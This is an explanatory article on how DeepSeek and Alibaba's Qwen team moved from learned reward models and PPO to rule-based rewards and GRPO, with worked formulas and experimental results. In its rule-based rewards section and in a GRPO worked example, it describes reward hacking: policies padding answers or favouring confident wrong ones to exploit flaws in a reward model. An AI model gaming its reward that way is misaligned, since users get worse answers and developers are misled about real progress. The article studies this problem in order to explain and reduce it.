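# How DeepSeek and Qwen moved from learned reward models to rule-based rewards and GRPO

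## What are learned rewards, rule-based rewards, PPO and GRPO?

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its outputs and then adjusting it to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers of large language models use it late in training, when they turn a program that continues text into an assistant that answers questions. Between 2023 and 2025, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and the Qwen team at the Chinese technology group Alibaba both changed the algorithm that converts scores into adjustments, moving from PPO and DPO to GRPO. They also changed how they score outputs on tasks with checkable answers, replacing a trained model with a fixed rule.

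### From pretraining to reinforcement learning

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the developer trains it to predict the next token across trillions of tokens, mostly from the web. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives the example of a base model that receives the question "What is the capital of France?" and continues with the same question about Germany and Italy, which is a reasonable continuation but doesn't answer the question.

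Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) addresses this by imitation. The developer collects prompts with good responses and continues next-token training on them, usually computing the loss only on the response tokens. After SFT, the model answers questions in the expected format. But SFT only provides examples to copy, not examples to avoid, and it doesn't evaluate the responses the model would write on its own. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, now called the policy, writes its own responses. Each whole response receives a score, and training uses these scores to make some responses more likely and others less likely.

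Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI set the pattern for this sequence with InstructGPT, which they described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They hired 40 contractors to write example responses and rank the outputs of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time. They used about 13,000 prompts for SFT, 33,000 for the rankings and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. The contractors preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. The procedure became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and OpenAI used it again for ChatGPT.

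### How a reward model learns from comparisons

Human raters can't score every response during training, so in RLHF developers train a reward model to do it. A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Developers usually build it from their existing language model by adding a small output layer that produces a score instead of the next token.

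Its training data are comparisons. For InstructGPT the contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and each ranking breaks up into pairs: six pairs from four responses, 36 from nine. For every pair, training reduces the Bradley-Terry loss, which takes its name from a statistical model of paired comparisons:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the response the person chose, $y_r$ the one they rejected, and $r$ the reward model's score. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns the gap between the two scores into a probability that a person would prefer the chosen response. If the scores are equal, that probability is 50 per cent and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen response is two points ahead, the probability is 88 per cent and the loss falls to 0.13; if it is two points behind, the loss is 2.13. Training reduces the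 loss by raising the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding ten to every score would change nothing, so a score of seven has meaning only relative to other scores from the same reward model. The scores also depend on who compared the responses. Ouyang and colleagues describe InstructGPT as aligned to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and don't claim to have captured human values in general. A reward model is a proxy for what its developers want, fitted to a finite sample of choices made by particular people.

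### PPO, the value model and the KL penalty

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) was the standard algorithm of early RLHF. In each round, roughly, the policy writes a response to each prompt in a batch, and the reward model scores the finished responses. PPO then makes each token in a response more or less likely. The raw score is a poor guide to which, because a score of five might be excellent on a hard prompt and mediocre on an easy one, so PPO needs a baseline to compare it with.

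The baseline comes from a value model, or critic, a second neural network that is often as large as the policy. It predicts from a partial response how much reward the finished response will earn. The advantage is the reward minus this prediction. In an example of Lambert's, a response earns a reward of 0.73. The value model predicts 0.45 at the first token, so the advantage there is 0.28. Near the end of the response it predicts 0.71, so the advantage is only 0.02. Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. PPO also limits how far one batch can move the policy. Once a token's probability has shifted past a set margin in the intended direction, that token contributes nothing more to the update.

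The reward model scores finished responses and stays fixed while PPO runs. The value model predicts those scores from unfinished responses, and it has to keep training alongside the policy because the policy's responses keep changing. The two are easy to confuse because both are language models that output numbers, and InstructGPT's value model started from the reward model's weights.

There is one more part. Developers keep a frozen copy of the model as it stood after SFT, the reference model, and subtract a penalty from the reward as the policy drifts away from it. The policy then maximises

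$$r(x, y) - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much the policy $\pi$ differs from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the price of differing. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, explain why the penalty takes this form: it grows very large when the policy starts to produce text that the reference model treats as practically impossible. It discourages the policy from wandering into gibberish that happens to score well. They also count the cost of the whole arrangement, which is four large models in memory at once: policy, reference model, reward model and value model.

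Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which appeared in 2023, needs no separate reward model, and the policy generates no new responses during training. DPO trains the policy directly on the same pairs of chosen and rejected responses. It raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the reference model's probabilities.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, keeps PPO's sampling, limit on each update and KL penalty, but drops the value model. It instead uses the average reward of several responses to the same prompt as the baseline.

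### Rule-based rewards and reward hacking

A rule-based reward is a score computed by a fixed program rather than a trained network. For a language model, the program might compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known result, or run generated code against a set of tests. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) writes the reward as a function that takes a prompt and a response and returns, in the simplest case, 0 or 1. Many researchers call these scores "verifiable rewards" and call training with them reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) gave the method that name in *Tülu 3*, where they used it on mathematics problems and on instructions with checkable constraints.

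Such a rule needs no human comparisons, and Wang and colleagues regard it as a stronger training signal than human preference wherever correctness is objective. But many requests, such as those for a short story, have no objectively correct answer. In a sample of customer prompts that Ouyang and colleagues had sorted by type, 45.6 per cent asked for open-ended generation and 11.2 per cent for brainstorming. Classification, extraction and questions about a supplied text, the categories closest to having one right answer, made up 8 per cent in total. Those prompts were sent to a 2022 system, and the mix has surely changed since.

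Reward hacking means scoring highly by exploiting flaws in the reward without doing what its designers intended. If a call centre pays its staff by the number of calls they finish, some of them will learn to hang up on callers with difficult problems, which raises the count but makes the service worse. Similarly, if a reward model's training comparisons happened to favour long answers, it will give high scores to padding, and a policy trained against it will learn to pad its answers.

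Researchers can sometimes measure this. Wang and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic split their preference data in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They trained a policy against one reward model and used the other only to check it. The two scores agreed early in training, but at high rewards the reward model used in training scored the policy higher than the held-out one did. Some of the apparent progress was therefore specific to one reward model's errors. The effect was weaker with larger reward models, which suggests that a poor proxy makes the problem worse, but the experiment does not show that a large enough reward model would eliminate it.

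### The algorithm and the reward source are separate choices

PPO and GRPO both use a number assigned to each response to update the model, regardless of where the number came from. Lambert states in his comparison of the algorithms that each works with either a learned reward model or verifiable rewards. Developers have used all four combinations.

| | Learned reward model | Rule-based reward |
|---|---|---|
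| **PPO** | InstructGPT | Tülu 3 |
| **GRPO** | DeepSeek-R1 (general prompts) | DeepSeek-R1-Zero |

Tülu 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, was trained with a rule-based reward and PPO with a value model. In the last stage of training, a response earned a reward only if a program had verified it as correct. The team also trained a reward model and used it to give the value model its starting weights, as InstructGPT's developers had done. DeepSeek used GRPO with both rule-based and learned rewards. It trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental model, by reinforcement learning straight from a base model, with rules supplying the reward. For the final stage of DeepSeek-R1, it used rules for reasoning problems and reward models for general preferences.

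GRPO removes PPO's value model, but it still needs a reward for every response, and a reward model can provide it. Even specialists blur the distinction between GRPO and rule-based rewards. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of reward methods, says that GRPO "avoids the reward and value model of PPO", which is right only about the value model. The mistake is understandable, because DeepSeek-R1 made GRPO and rule-based rewards famous together.

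To find out which part of a training method produced a result, researchers have to vary the parts one at a time. *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, describes training the same model with PPO and GRPO, each with two different rewards. One reward is for correctness, and the other also accounts for how verifiable an answer is. Each pair of runs uses the same starting weights, data and optimiser settings. The separation is still imperfect, because the GRPO run with the new reward also omits a step that rescales the advantages. Comparisons between a PPO model from one year and a GRPO model from the next, with different data and a different reward, are far harder to interpret.

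The distinction between the source of the reward and the training algorithm matters most for reward hacking, because GRPO does not by itself prevent it. Suppose the policy writes four responses to one prompt, and a reward model gives three honest attempts a score of 2 and a confident, padded, wrong answer a score of 6. The group average is 3, so the wrong answer is 3 points above average and the honest attempts are 1 point below. GRPO therefore makes the wrong answer more likely and the others less likely. PPO would compare the scores with a value model's prediction instead, and it would also make the wrong answer more likely unless that prediction was at least 6. Replacing the value model changes the baseline but does not correct the score. To do that, a developer has to change the source of the reward, and a rule helps only to the extent that it has no gaps to exploit.

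## How does GRPO work, and why did DeepSeek drop the value model?

DeepSeek introduced GRPO in early 2024 while training a 7-billion-parameter model for mathematics. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang et al., 2024) describes it as a variant of PPO that takes its baseline from a group of responses instead of a value model.

### From a group of responses to an update

A training step starts with a question $x$. The policy writes a group of $G$ responses, $y_1$ to $y_G$, choosing tokens partly at random so that the responses differ. Shao and colleagues used 64 responses per question. A scorer then assigns the rewards $r_1$ to $r_G$. In DeepSeekMath the scorer was a trained reward model. The advantage of response $i$ is

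$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

The mean is the baseline, and the standard deviation measures how far the rewards in the group typically lie from it. Dividing by the standard deviation puts the rewards for all questions on one scale, whether they originally ran from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100.

When each response gets a single reward, GRPO gives all its tokens the same advantage. It therefore rewards or penalises the response as a whole, including any mistaken steps in a solution that reaches the right answer. PPO can in principle distinguish good steps from bad ones within a response, because its value model makes a new prediction at each token. Shao and colleagues also tried a version of GRPO in which a process reward model scores each reasoning step. This version normalises all the step scores in the group together, and a token's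 advantage is the sum of the normalised scores for the steps that end at or after it. It did better in their experiments, but it needs a reward model that can judge unfinished reasoning.

With the advantages in hand, training adjusts the policy to increase this objective:

$$\mathcal{J}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{mean}(J_1, \dots, J_G)\big], \qquad J_i = \frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t}\Big\{\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t}, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\big) - \beta\, D_{i,t}\Big\}$$

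Here $\theta$ denotes the policy's parameters, $J_i$ is the contribution of response $i$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over questions and the groups of responses sampled for them. Response $i$ has $|y_i|$ tokens, indexed by $t$. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is a token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated the response. The constant $\varepsilon$ limits the update, $D_{i,t}$ is the KL penalty at that token, and $\beta$ is the penalty's weight.

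The clipping limit works as it does in PPO. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.2 and a token in a good response had a probability of 10 per cent when the policy wrote it. Raising the probability to 12 per cent brings the ratio to 1.2, and raising it further in that round doesn't increase the objective. For a token in a bad response, the objective stops increasing once the probability falls to 8 per cent. Clipping had no effect in DeepSeekMath because the team made only one update after each round of sampling, when the current policy is still the one that wrote the responses and every ratio equals 1. It matters when a developer uses one batch of responses for several updates, as DeepSeek did with later models.

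For the KL penalty, Shao and colleagues used an estimate that needs only two probabilities per token:

$$D_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - 1$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ are the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give to the token, given the question and everything before it in the response. If they agree, the ratio is 1 and the penalty is 0. If the reference model gives the token 10 per cent, the penalty is 0.19 when the policy gives it 20 per cent and 0.31 when the policy gives it 5 per cent. The team set $\beta$ to 0.04. GRPO puts the penalty directly into the objective instead of subtracting it from the reward, so the advantage depends only on the rewards.

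### Two worked examples

Suppose the policy answers a math problem eight times and gets it right twice, and a rule gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of $(1 - 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73$, and each wrong one has an advantage of $(0 - 0.25)/0.433 = -0.58$. The two positive advantages add up to 3.46 and the six negative ones to −3.46.

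The rarer outcome in a group always receives the larger update. If only one of the eight is correct, its advantage rises to +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38 each. If seven are correct, the single failure gets −2.65.

If all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the advantages are zero and the question affects the policy only through the KL penalty. This happens often when questions are very easy or very hard. When the policy solves a problem one time in a hundred, 92 per cent of groups of eight contain no correct answer. With groups of 64 the figure is 53 per cent, but each group takes eight times as much computation to generate.

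A learned reward model behaves differently when every answer in a group is wrong. Suppose it gives four wrong answers scores of 0.10, 0.12, 0.14 and 0.16. These scores are good in absolute terms, since they are all low and close together. But their mean is 0.13 and their standard deviation is only 0.022, so the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. Scores of 10, 20, 30 and 40 would give the same advantages. The wrong answer that scored 0.16 is reinforced more than three-quarters as strongly as a correct answer was in the group of eight.

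Whether this does harm depends on what caused the small gaps. If the 0.16 answer had one slip at the end and the 0.10 answer was nonsense, the update is useful, and a 0/1 rule would not have captured the difference. Shao and colleagues had this in mind when they wrote that group comparison suits reward models, which learn from comparisons. But if the 0.16 answer was merely longer or more confident, GRPO trains the policy to write longer, more confident answers, as strongly as if the gaps were large. A 0/1 rule would have given all four answers 0 and left the policy unchanged.

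### Why DeepSeek dropped the value model

DeepSeek explained why it dropped the value model in *DeepSeekMath* and, at greater length, in the supplement to its 2025 *Nature* paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. One reason is the memory and computation that a value model requires. DeepSeek-V3, the model underlying DeepSeek-R1, has 671 billion parameters, so a value model of matching size would mean training a second network on that scale. GRPO reduces the four models of classic RLHF to three, and replacing the reward model with a rule leaves only the policy and the reference model. DeepSeek's training system moves each model out of the processors' memory when its phase is over, which eases the storage problem but doesn't reduce the computation needed to run and update a value model.

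DeepSeek also doubts that a value model can predict rewards well during long reasoning. In language model training, the reward usually comes only at the last token, and the value model has to learn an accurate prediction for every earlier position from that one number. This is harder with reasoning models because they revise their work. A model might set up the wrong equation early in a solution, then start again three thousand tokens later to correct the error. Until then, the solution looks wrong, but its chance of succeeding depends on how often the policy corrects such mistakes.

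That makes prediction difficult but not impossible. A policy that often corrects itself still has some average success rate from any given point, and a baseline only needs to estimate that average. ByteDance's later method, VAPO, kept a value model for long reasoning.

DeepSeek's remaining argument is that PPO discourages long responses when it subtracts a KL penalty from the reward at every token, because the penalties add up. Suppose each token adds 0.01 to the measured divergence and $\beta$ is 0.04. A response of 1,000 tokens then loses 0.4 points and one of 10,000 tokens loses 4, while the reward for a correct answer is only 1. This gives the policy a reason to keep its answers short, which is a problem if the developer wants it to learn to reason at length. GRPO instead averages the penalty over the response. This argument supports moving the KL penalty but not dropping the value model,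 since a developer could keep PPO's value model and either put the penalty in the objective or set $\beta$ to zero.

When training DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek also periodically replaced the reference model with the latest policy. The penalty therefore limited how far the policy drifted from a recent version of itself, rather than from the original model. Training a reasoning model can take thousands of steps, and a policy tied to its starting point would have little room to explore.

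### How PPO compared with GRPO in DeepSeek's own test

The supplement directly compares PPO and GRPO on MATH, a collection of competition problems. DeepSeek used each algorithm to train DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, which has 16 billion parameters and uses 2.4 billion of them per token. The result depended on one PPO setting, $\lambda$, which controls how much PPO relies on its value model.

PPO usually computes advantages by Generalized Advantage Estimation. Ignoring the discount factor, which serves no purpose here, the advantage at token $t$ is

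$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + V_{t+1} - V_t$$

where $V_t$ is the value model's prediction before token $t$ and $r_t$ is any reward that arrives at that token. Each $\delta$ measures how much better or worse things look after one more token. When $\lambda$ is 1, the intermediate predictions cancel out. What is left is the final reward minus $V_t$, and the value model serves only as a baseline. When $\lambda$ is 0.95, the final reward loses 5 per cent of its weight for every token that separates it from token $t$. Fifty tokens before the end, 8 per cent of the weight remains; two hundred tokens before the end, less than a hundredth of one per cent. Most of a long solution then learns from changes in the value model's predictions and hardly at all from whether the answer was right.

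PPO did considerably worse than GRPO when λ, a setting in its advantage estimate, was 0.95, the default in most open-source implementations. It came close to GRPO when λ was 1.0. This fits DeepSeek's doubts about predicting rewards from partial responses, since PPO relies on those predictions at 0.95 and mostly bypasses them at 1.0. But it is little evidence that a group average is a better baseline than a well-run value model. DeepSeek concludes that PPO can reach similar performance but needs more tuning, as well as memory and compute for another model.

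For a developer with limited hardware, this is a strong case for GRPO, but a narrower one than GRPO's reputation suggests. The comparison covers one fairly small model and one benchmark. It doesn't show how the two algorithms would compare at the scale of DeepSeek-R1, where a value model's task would be hardest and careful tuning would take the most compute.

### The length and difficulty biases

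The GRPO objective divides by the length of the response and by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, while PPO's original formula does neither. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued that both divisions distort training and proposed removing them. They called the result Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO Done Right".

Dividing by length gives long wrong answers a weaker correction per token than short ones. In the group of eight, each wrong answer had an advantage of −0.58, so each token carries a penalty of 0.0058 if the answer is 100 tokens long, but only 0.00058 if it is 1,000 tokens long. Short correct answers likewise get a stronger push per token than long ones. Over many updates, the policy drifts towards short correct answers and long wrong ones.

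DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses grew steadily longer during training, and many readers took this as a sign that the model was learning to reflect. Liu, Chen and colleagues suspected that GRPO's formula caused part of the growth. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small base model from Alibaba, on MATH problems with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Responses lengthened under both standard GRPO and Dr. GRPO while the reward was rising, but after the gains slowed, they kept lengthening only under standard GRPO. On five mathematics benchmarks, the model trained with Dr. GRPO gave much shorter wrong answers without losing accuracy. The team saw a similar difference with Meta's Llama-3.2-3B after giving it extra pretraining on mathematics.

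It is uncertain how much of this applies to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, because we can't tell from the published equations what the code did. The formulas in the *Nature* supplement and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) don't divide by length, and both use a single ratio for the whole response instead of one for each token. Taken literally, that would be an odd way to train on long answers. If each of 1,000 tokens became 0.1 per cent more likely, the ratio for the whole response would be about 2.7, far outside any normal clipping range. DeepSeek probably wrote the formula in shorthand, and its later reports return to the version with a ratio for each token and a division by length.

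The length bias also appears in implementations of PPO. Liu, Chen and colleagues checked five popular open-source ones and found that all five divide by response length, although PPO's formula doesn't call for it. They suspect that programmers carried the habit over from pretraining, where every sequence has the same length and the division is harmless.

Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each question counts. In a group with four right answers out of eight, the standard deviation is 0.5, and the division doubles every update. With one right answer out of eight it is 0.33, and the division triples them. Questions that the policy nearly always fails, or nearly always solves, gain weight relative to those in between. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) derives the exact weight for large groups. If $p$ is the policy's chance of solving a question,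 the weight is

$$w(p) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

This weight is 2 when the success rate $p$ is one half and about 10 when $p$ is 1 or 99 per cent, whereas Dr. GRPO gives every question a weight of 1. In effect, Dr. GRPO maximises the average success rate, and GRPO maximises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, a stretched version of that rate. Both objectives are highest when the policy solves every question, but during training GRPO puts relatively more weight on very hard and very easy questions. A developer might want extra weight on the hardest questions, but there is a less obvious reason to want it on questions the policy already gets right 99 per cent of the time.

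GRPO has another bias, which dividing by the standard deviation rescales but does not remove. Training learns nothing from groups whose answers are all right or all wrong, and the mixed groups that remain are unrepresentative. Suppose the policy solves a question 10 per cent of the time and answers it in groups of eight. Among the mixed groups, the average success rate is about 18 per cent, so the baseline is too high and a correct answer gets too little credit. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that, in general, GRPO gives too little credit to correct answers on hard questions and too much to correct answers on sufficiently easy ones. A value model that learned from many questions would not depend on one small group in this way, but it would have errors of its own.

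Without dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards or by response length, GRPO is close to an older method, REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, which dates from 2019. That method compares each response with the average of the others in its group. In the group of eight with two correct answers, the baseline for a correct answer would be 1/7, giving it an advantage of 0.86. GRPO includes the answer itself in the average, which gives 0.75. For a given group size, the two advantages always differ by the same factor, so a change in the learning rate can compensate for the difference.

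Liu, Chen and colleagues also dropped the KL penalty. A reward model is reliable only on text that resembles its training data, and the penalty keeps the policy producing such text. They argued that an answer matcher doesn't have this limitation, so the penalty is of little use and the reference model only takes up memory. Here the source of the reward does affect the choice of algorithm. The argument holds only if the rule is accurate on whatever unusual text the policy learns to produce.

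### Tests of the repairs at Alibaba

By mid-2025, researchers had published so many modifications to GRPO, with such conflicting advice, that a team led from Alibaba tested the common ones separately. In *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used one software framework and Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, including both base models and versions that had already been post-trained. They trained the models on easy, medium and hard sets of 5,000 mathematics problems each.

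Dividing by the standard deviation hurt training mainly on easy problems. The policy soon answered nearly all of them correctly, so the rewards varied little, and dividing by a tiny number produced oversized, unstable updates. Removing the division made training steadier and more effective. On hard problems, the rewards stayed varied and the division made little difference. This test used a mean taken over the whole batch of questions, so it is only indirect evidence about GRPO's group version.

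They then compared two ways of dividing while still subtracting the group mean, and preferred dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch. This is a compromise between GRPO and Dr. GRPO. Every question in a batch gets the same scaling, so easy and hard questions no longer gain weight over the rest. In the example of the four wrong answers, a batch standard deviation of 0.4 would give the answer that scored 0.16 an advantage of 0.08 instead of 1.34.

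The effect of removing GRPO's length bias depended on the starting model. Weighting every token in the batch equally, instead of every response, helped base models, especially on hard problems. For models that had already been post-trained, GRPO's original division by response length usually worked better, even though it does mathematically introduce the bias.

The team combined the batch-wide standard deviation with equal token weights and called the result Lite PPO, though it has no value model. On base models it outperformed GRPO and DAPO, a more elaborate variant. The researchers caution that all their experiments used Qwen3 and that other model families might respond differently. The models were also small compared with the companies' flagship systems.

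### What DeepSeek changed in its own version

DeepSeek later changed GRPO's formula but kept the name. In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the advantage is the reward minus the group mean, without the division by the standard deviation that DeepSeek's formulas had included since 2024. DeepSeek still divides by response length, although Liu, Chen and colleagues had recommended removing both divisions.

| | Probability ratio | Divides by response length | Divides by standard deviation |
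|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath (2024) | per token | yes | yes, of the group |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) and DeepSeek-R1 (2025), as published | per response | no | yes, of the group |
| Dr. GRPO (2025) | per token | no | no |
| Lite PPO (2025) | per token | no | yes, of the whole batch |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025) | per token | yes | no |

Dropping the standard deviation matters more when some of the rewards come from a model. DeepSeek trained V3.2 on reasoning, agent tasks and general requests in a single reinforcement learning stage. Rules scored the first two, and a generative reward model scored the general requests. Under the new formula, the four wrong answers with scores between 0.10 and 0.16 would have advantages between −0.03 and +0.03. A correct answer in the group of eight would have an advantage of +0.75, which is 25 times the largest of these, compared with only 1.3 times under the old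 formula. Small differences in a model's scores now produce small updates. But the developer has to keep the scorers on comparable scales, because GRPO no longer equalises them.

DeepSeek also corrected the KL penalty. The original estimate can produce very large gradients when the policy gives a token a much lower probability than the reference model does. If the reference model gives a token 10 per cent and the policy gives it 0.1 per cent, the penalty's gradient pushes the token's probability back up with a weight of 99. DeepSeek found that such large weights produced noisy updates, which accumulated and made training unstable. The V3.2 version multiplies the estimate by the ratio of the token's probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that generated the response. For a freshly generated response, this reduces the weight to 4.6. DeepSeek adds that the best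 penalty strength varies by subject, and that in mathematics a weak penalty or none can give better results, which is consistent with the case for dropping it under rule-based rewards.

The other changes deal with a mismatch between the policy that generates the responses and the policy being trained on them. For efficiency, DeepSeek generates a large batch of responses and splits it into several updates, so the later updates use text from a slightly outdated policy. The software that generates text also computes slightly different probabilities from the software that trains the model. When training V3.2, DeepSeek therefore ignores a response if it has a negative advantage and the current policy's probabilities for that text differ too much from those used to generate it. Responses with positive advantages are kept, however old they are. DeepSeek reasons that a model learns most from its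 own mistakes, and that mistakes it would now rarely make can mislead it.

Two of the fixes make training match the way the model generated each token. DeepSeek's large models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. Small numerical differences can send the same token to different experts during generation and training, so the update adjusts parameters that didn't produce the token. DeepSeek records the route during generation and reuses it in training. It calls this step crucial for stability and has used it since the March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3. The generation software also excludes very unlikely tokens from the random draw. Training now applies the same exclusions, so both probabilities in the ratio are calculated over the same set of tokens.

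None of these fixes brings back the value model. In the model card for the DeepSeek-V4 preview, DeepSeek describes training separate expert models for different subjects with SFT and GRPO, then combining them by on-policy distillation. In this step, a single model writes its own responses and learns to match the experts' predictions on them.

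## How did DeepSeek's rewards change between early 2024 and DeepSeek-V3?

DeepSeek adopted GRPO in February 2024, but for most of that year it still relied on learned reward models in mathematics and coding. It already used a rule to check which responses were correct, but it used the results as labels to train a reward model, which then scored the policy's responses. In August 2024, DeepSeek used a rule to score responses directly when training a theorem-proving model. In December, it did the same for many of the questions used to train DeepSeek-V3, its general-purpose model.

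### Math-Shepherd's step-by-step rewards

DeepSeekMath's reward design comes from *Math-Shepherd*, a paper published two months earlier. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained two 7-billion-parameter models, LLaMA2 and Mistral, with PPO and a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. Peiyi Wang did the work as an intern at DeepSeek, and Wang and co-author Zhihong Shao were later two of DeepSeekMath's four core contributors.

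Earlier process reward models depended on people to mark each step, which is slow and expensive when the mathematics is hard. Wang, Li and colleagues instead defined a good step as one from which a solution can still reach the correct answer. To label a step, they gave the solution up to that point to another language model, the completer, which finished it $N$ times. A program then compared the final answers $a_1$ to $a_N$ with the known answer $a^*$. The "soft" label is the fraction that match:

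$$y = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[a_j = a^*]$$

The "hard" label is 1 if at least one answer matches and 0 otherwise. If three of eight answers match, the soft label is 0.375 and the hard label is 1. The team set $N = 8$ and trained on hard labels because a language model can learn the two labels as special tokens without any change to its design.

Like PPO's value model, the soft label estimates roughly the chance of success from a partial solution, but Math-Shepherd turns that estimate into the reward.

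A hard label can be wrong because the completer may recover from a bad step. If the completer recovers 10 per cent of the time, a bad step has a 34 per cent chance of being labelled good with four attempts and a 57 per cent chance with eight. The team compared the automatic labels with 160 steps they had marked by hand. With four attempts by a 70-billion-parameter completer, 86 per cent of the hard labels were right, and accuracy fell with more attempts.

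An example from a Hungarian school exam shows both the appeal of step scores and this weakness. The question asks for the thirteenth term of an arithmetic sequence whose first term is 18 and whose first six terms have the same sum as its first seven. The answer is −18. An outcome reward model, which scores only the whole solution, gave 0.84 to a solution ending in −8 and 0.73 to one ending in −18. Math-Shepherd ranked them correctly because it gave the wrong solution's faulty second step only 0.53 and its last step 0.38. But it also gave 0.85 to the second step of the solution ending in −18, which incorrectly writes the sum of the first six terms as $108 + 30d$ instead of $108 + 15d$.

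A process reward model trained on these labels did better on MATH than one trained on PRM800K, a set of steps labeled by people. But the automatic set was four times as large, and its solutions came from models more like the ones being tested, so the result doesn't show that its labels were more accurate. According to a later survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), comparative studies have found that automatic step labels can be less reliable than those from people or from a language model acting as judge.

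For reinforcement learning, the team gave a reward at the end of every step and compared the result with three alternatives. These are the accuracies for Mistral-7B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and on MATH:

| Training after SFT | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.9% | 28.6% |
| Rejection sampling | 79.0% | 29.9% |
| PPO with an outcome reward model | 81.8% | 31.3% |
| PPO with the process reward model | 84.1% | 33.0% |

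The order was the same for LLaMA2-7B. The table doesn't include PPO with the answer matcher itself as the reward. Only rejection sampling used the matcher directly. In that method, the developer samples several responses, keeps those with the right answer and fine-tunes the model on them, so the model never learns from its wrong answers.

The experiments also suggested that a reward model can become outdated. The team generated 256 solutions to each problem and chose either the most common answer or the solution that the reward model scored highest. On 500 MATH problems, before reinforcement learning, the reward model's choice was right 37.3 per cent of the time, compared with 35.1 per cent for the most common answer. After reinforcement learning, the reward model's choice was right 41.1 per cent of the time and the most common answer 42.3 per cent. On GSM8K the reward model kept a small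 lead. Wang, Li and colleagues suspected that their original reward model was no longer good enough to supervise the stronger policy.

Small reward models also did worse when choosing from more solutions, while those with 70 billion parameters kept improving. A flawed scorer would be expected to get worse, since each extra solution is another chance for it to overrate a wrong one. Reinforcement learning searches for high scores much more persistently than choosing once from 256 solutions does.

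### DeepSeekMath combined GRPO with a learned reward

Shao and colleagues replaced PPO with GRPO in February 2024 but kept the learned reward model. They trained it from their 7-billion-parameter base model and built its training set using Math-Shepherd's method.

Such a reward model differs from InstructGPT's, because no person compares responses. In Math-Shepherd's outcome version, the training data are single solutions with a label $y$, which is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The reward model gives each solution a score $r$ between 0 and 1, and training reduces the cross-entropy loss:

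$$\mathcal{L} = -\big[\,y \log r + (1-y)\log(1-r)\,\big]$$

A score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 if the solution is correct and 2.30 if it is wrong. The reward model therefore learns to predict the answer matcher's result.

Shao and colleagues used a network trained to predict whether an answer was correct, although a short program could check this exactly. They valued the prediction because it comes in degrees, so GRPO can distinguish between correct responses as well as between wrong ones. For example, a correct answer that followed from muddled reasoning might score 0.6 and one with a clean derivation 0.95, while the answer matcher would give both a 1. However, the reward model will sometimes score a wrong answer above a right one, which the answer matcher would do only if it misread an answer or its answer key contained an error.

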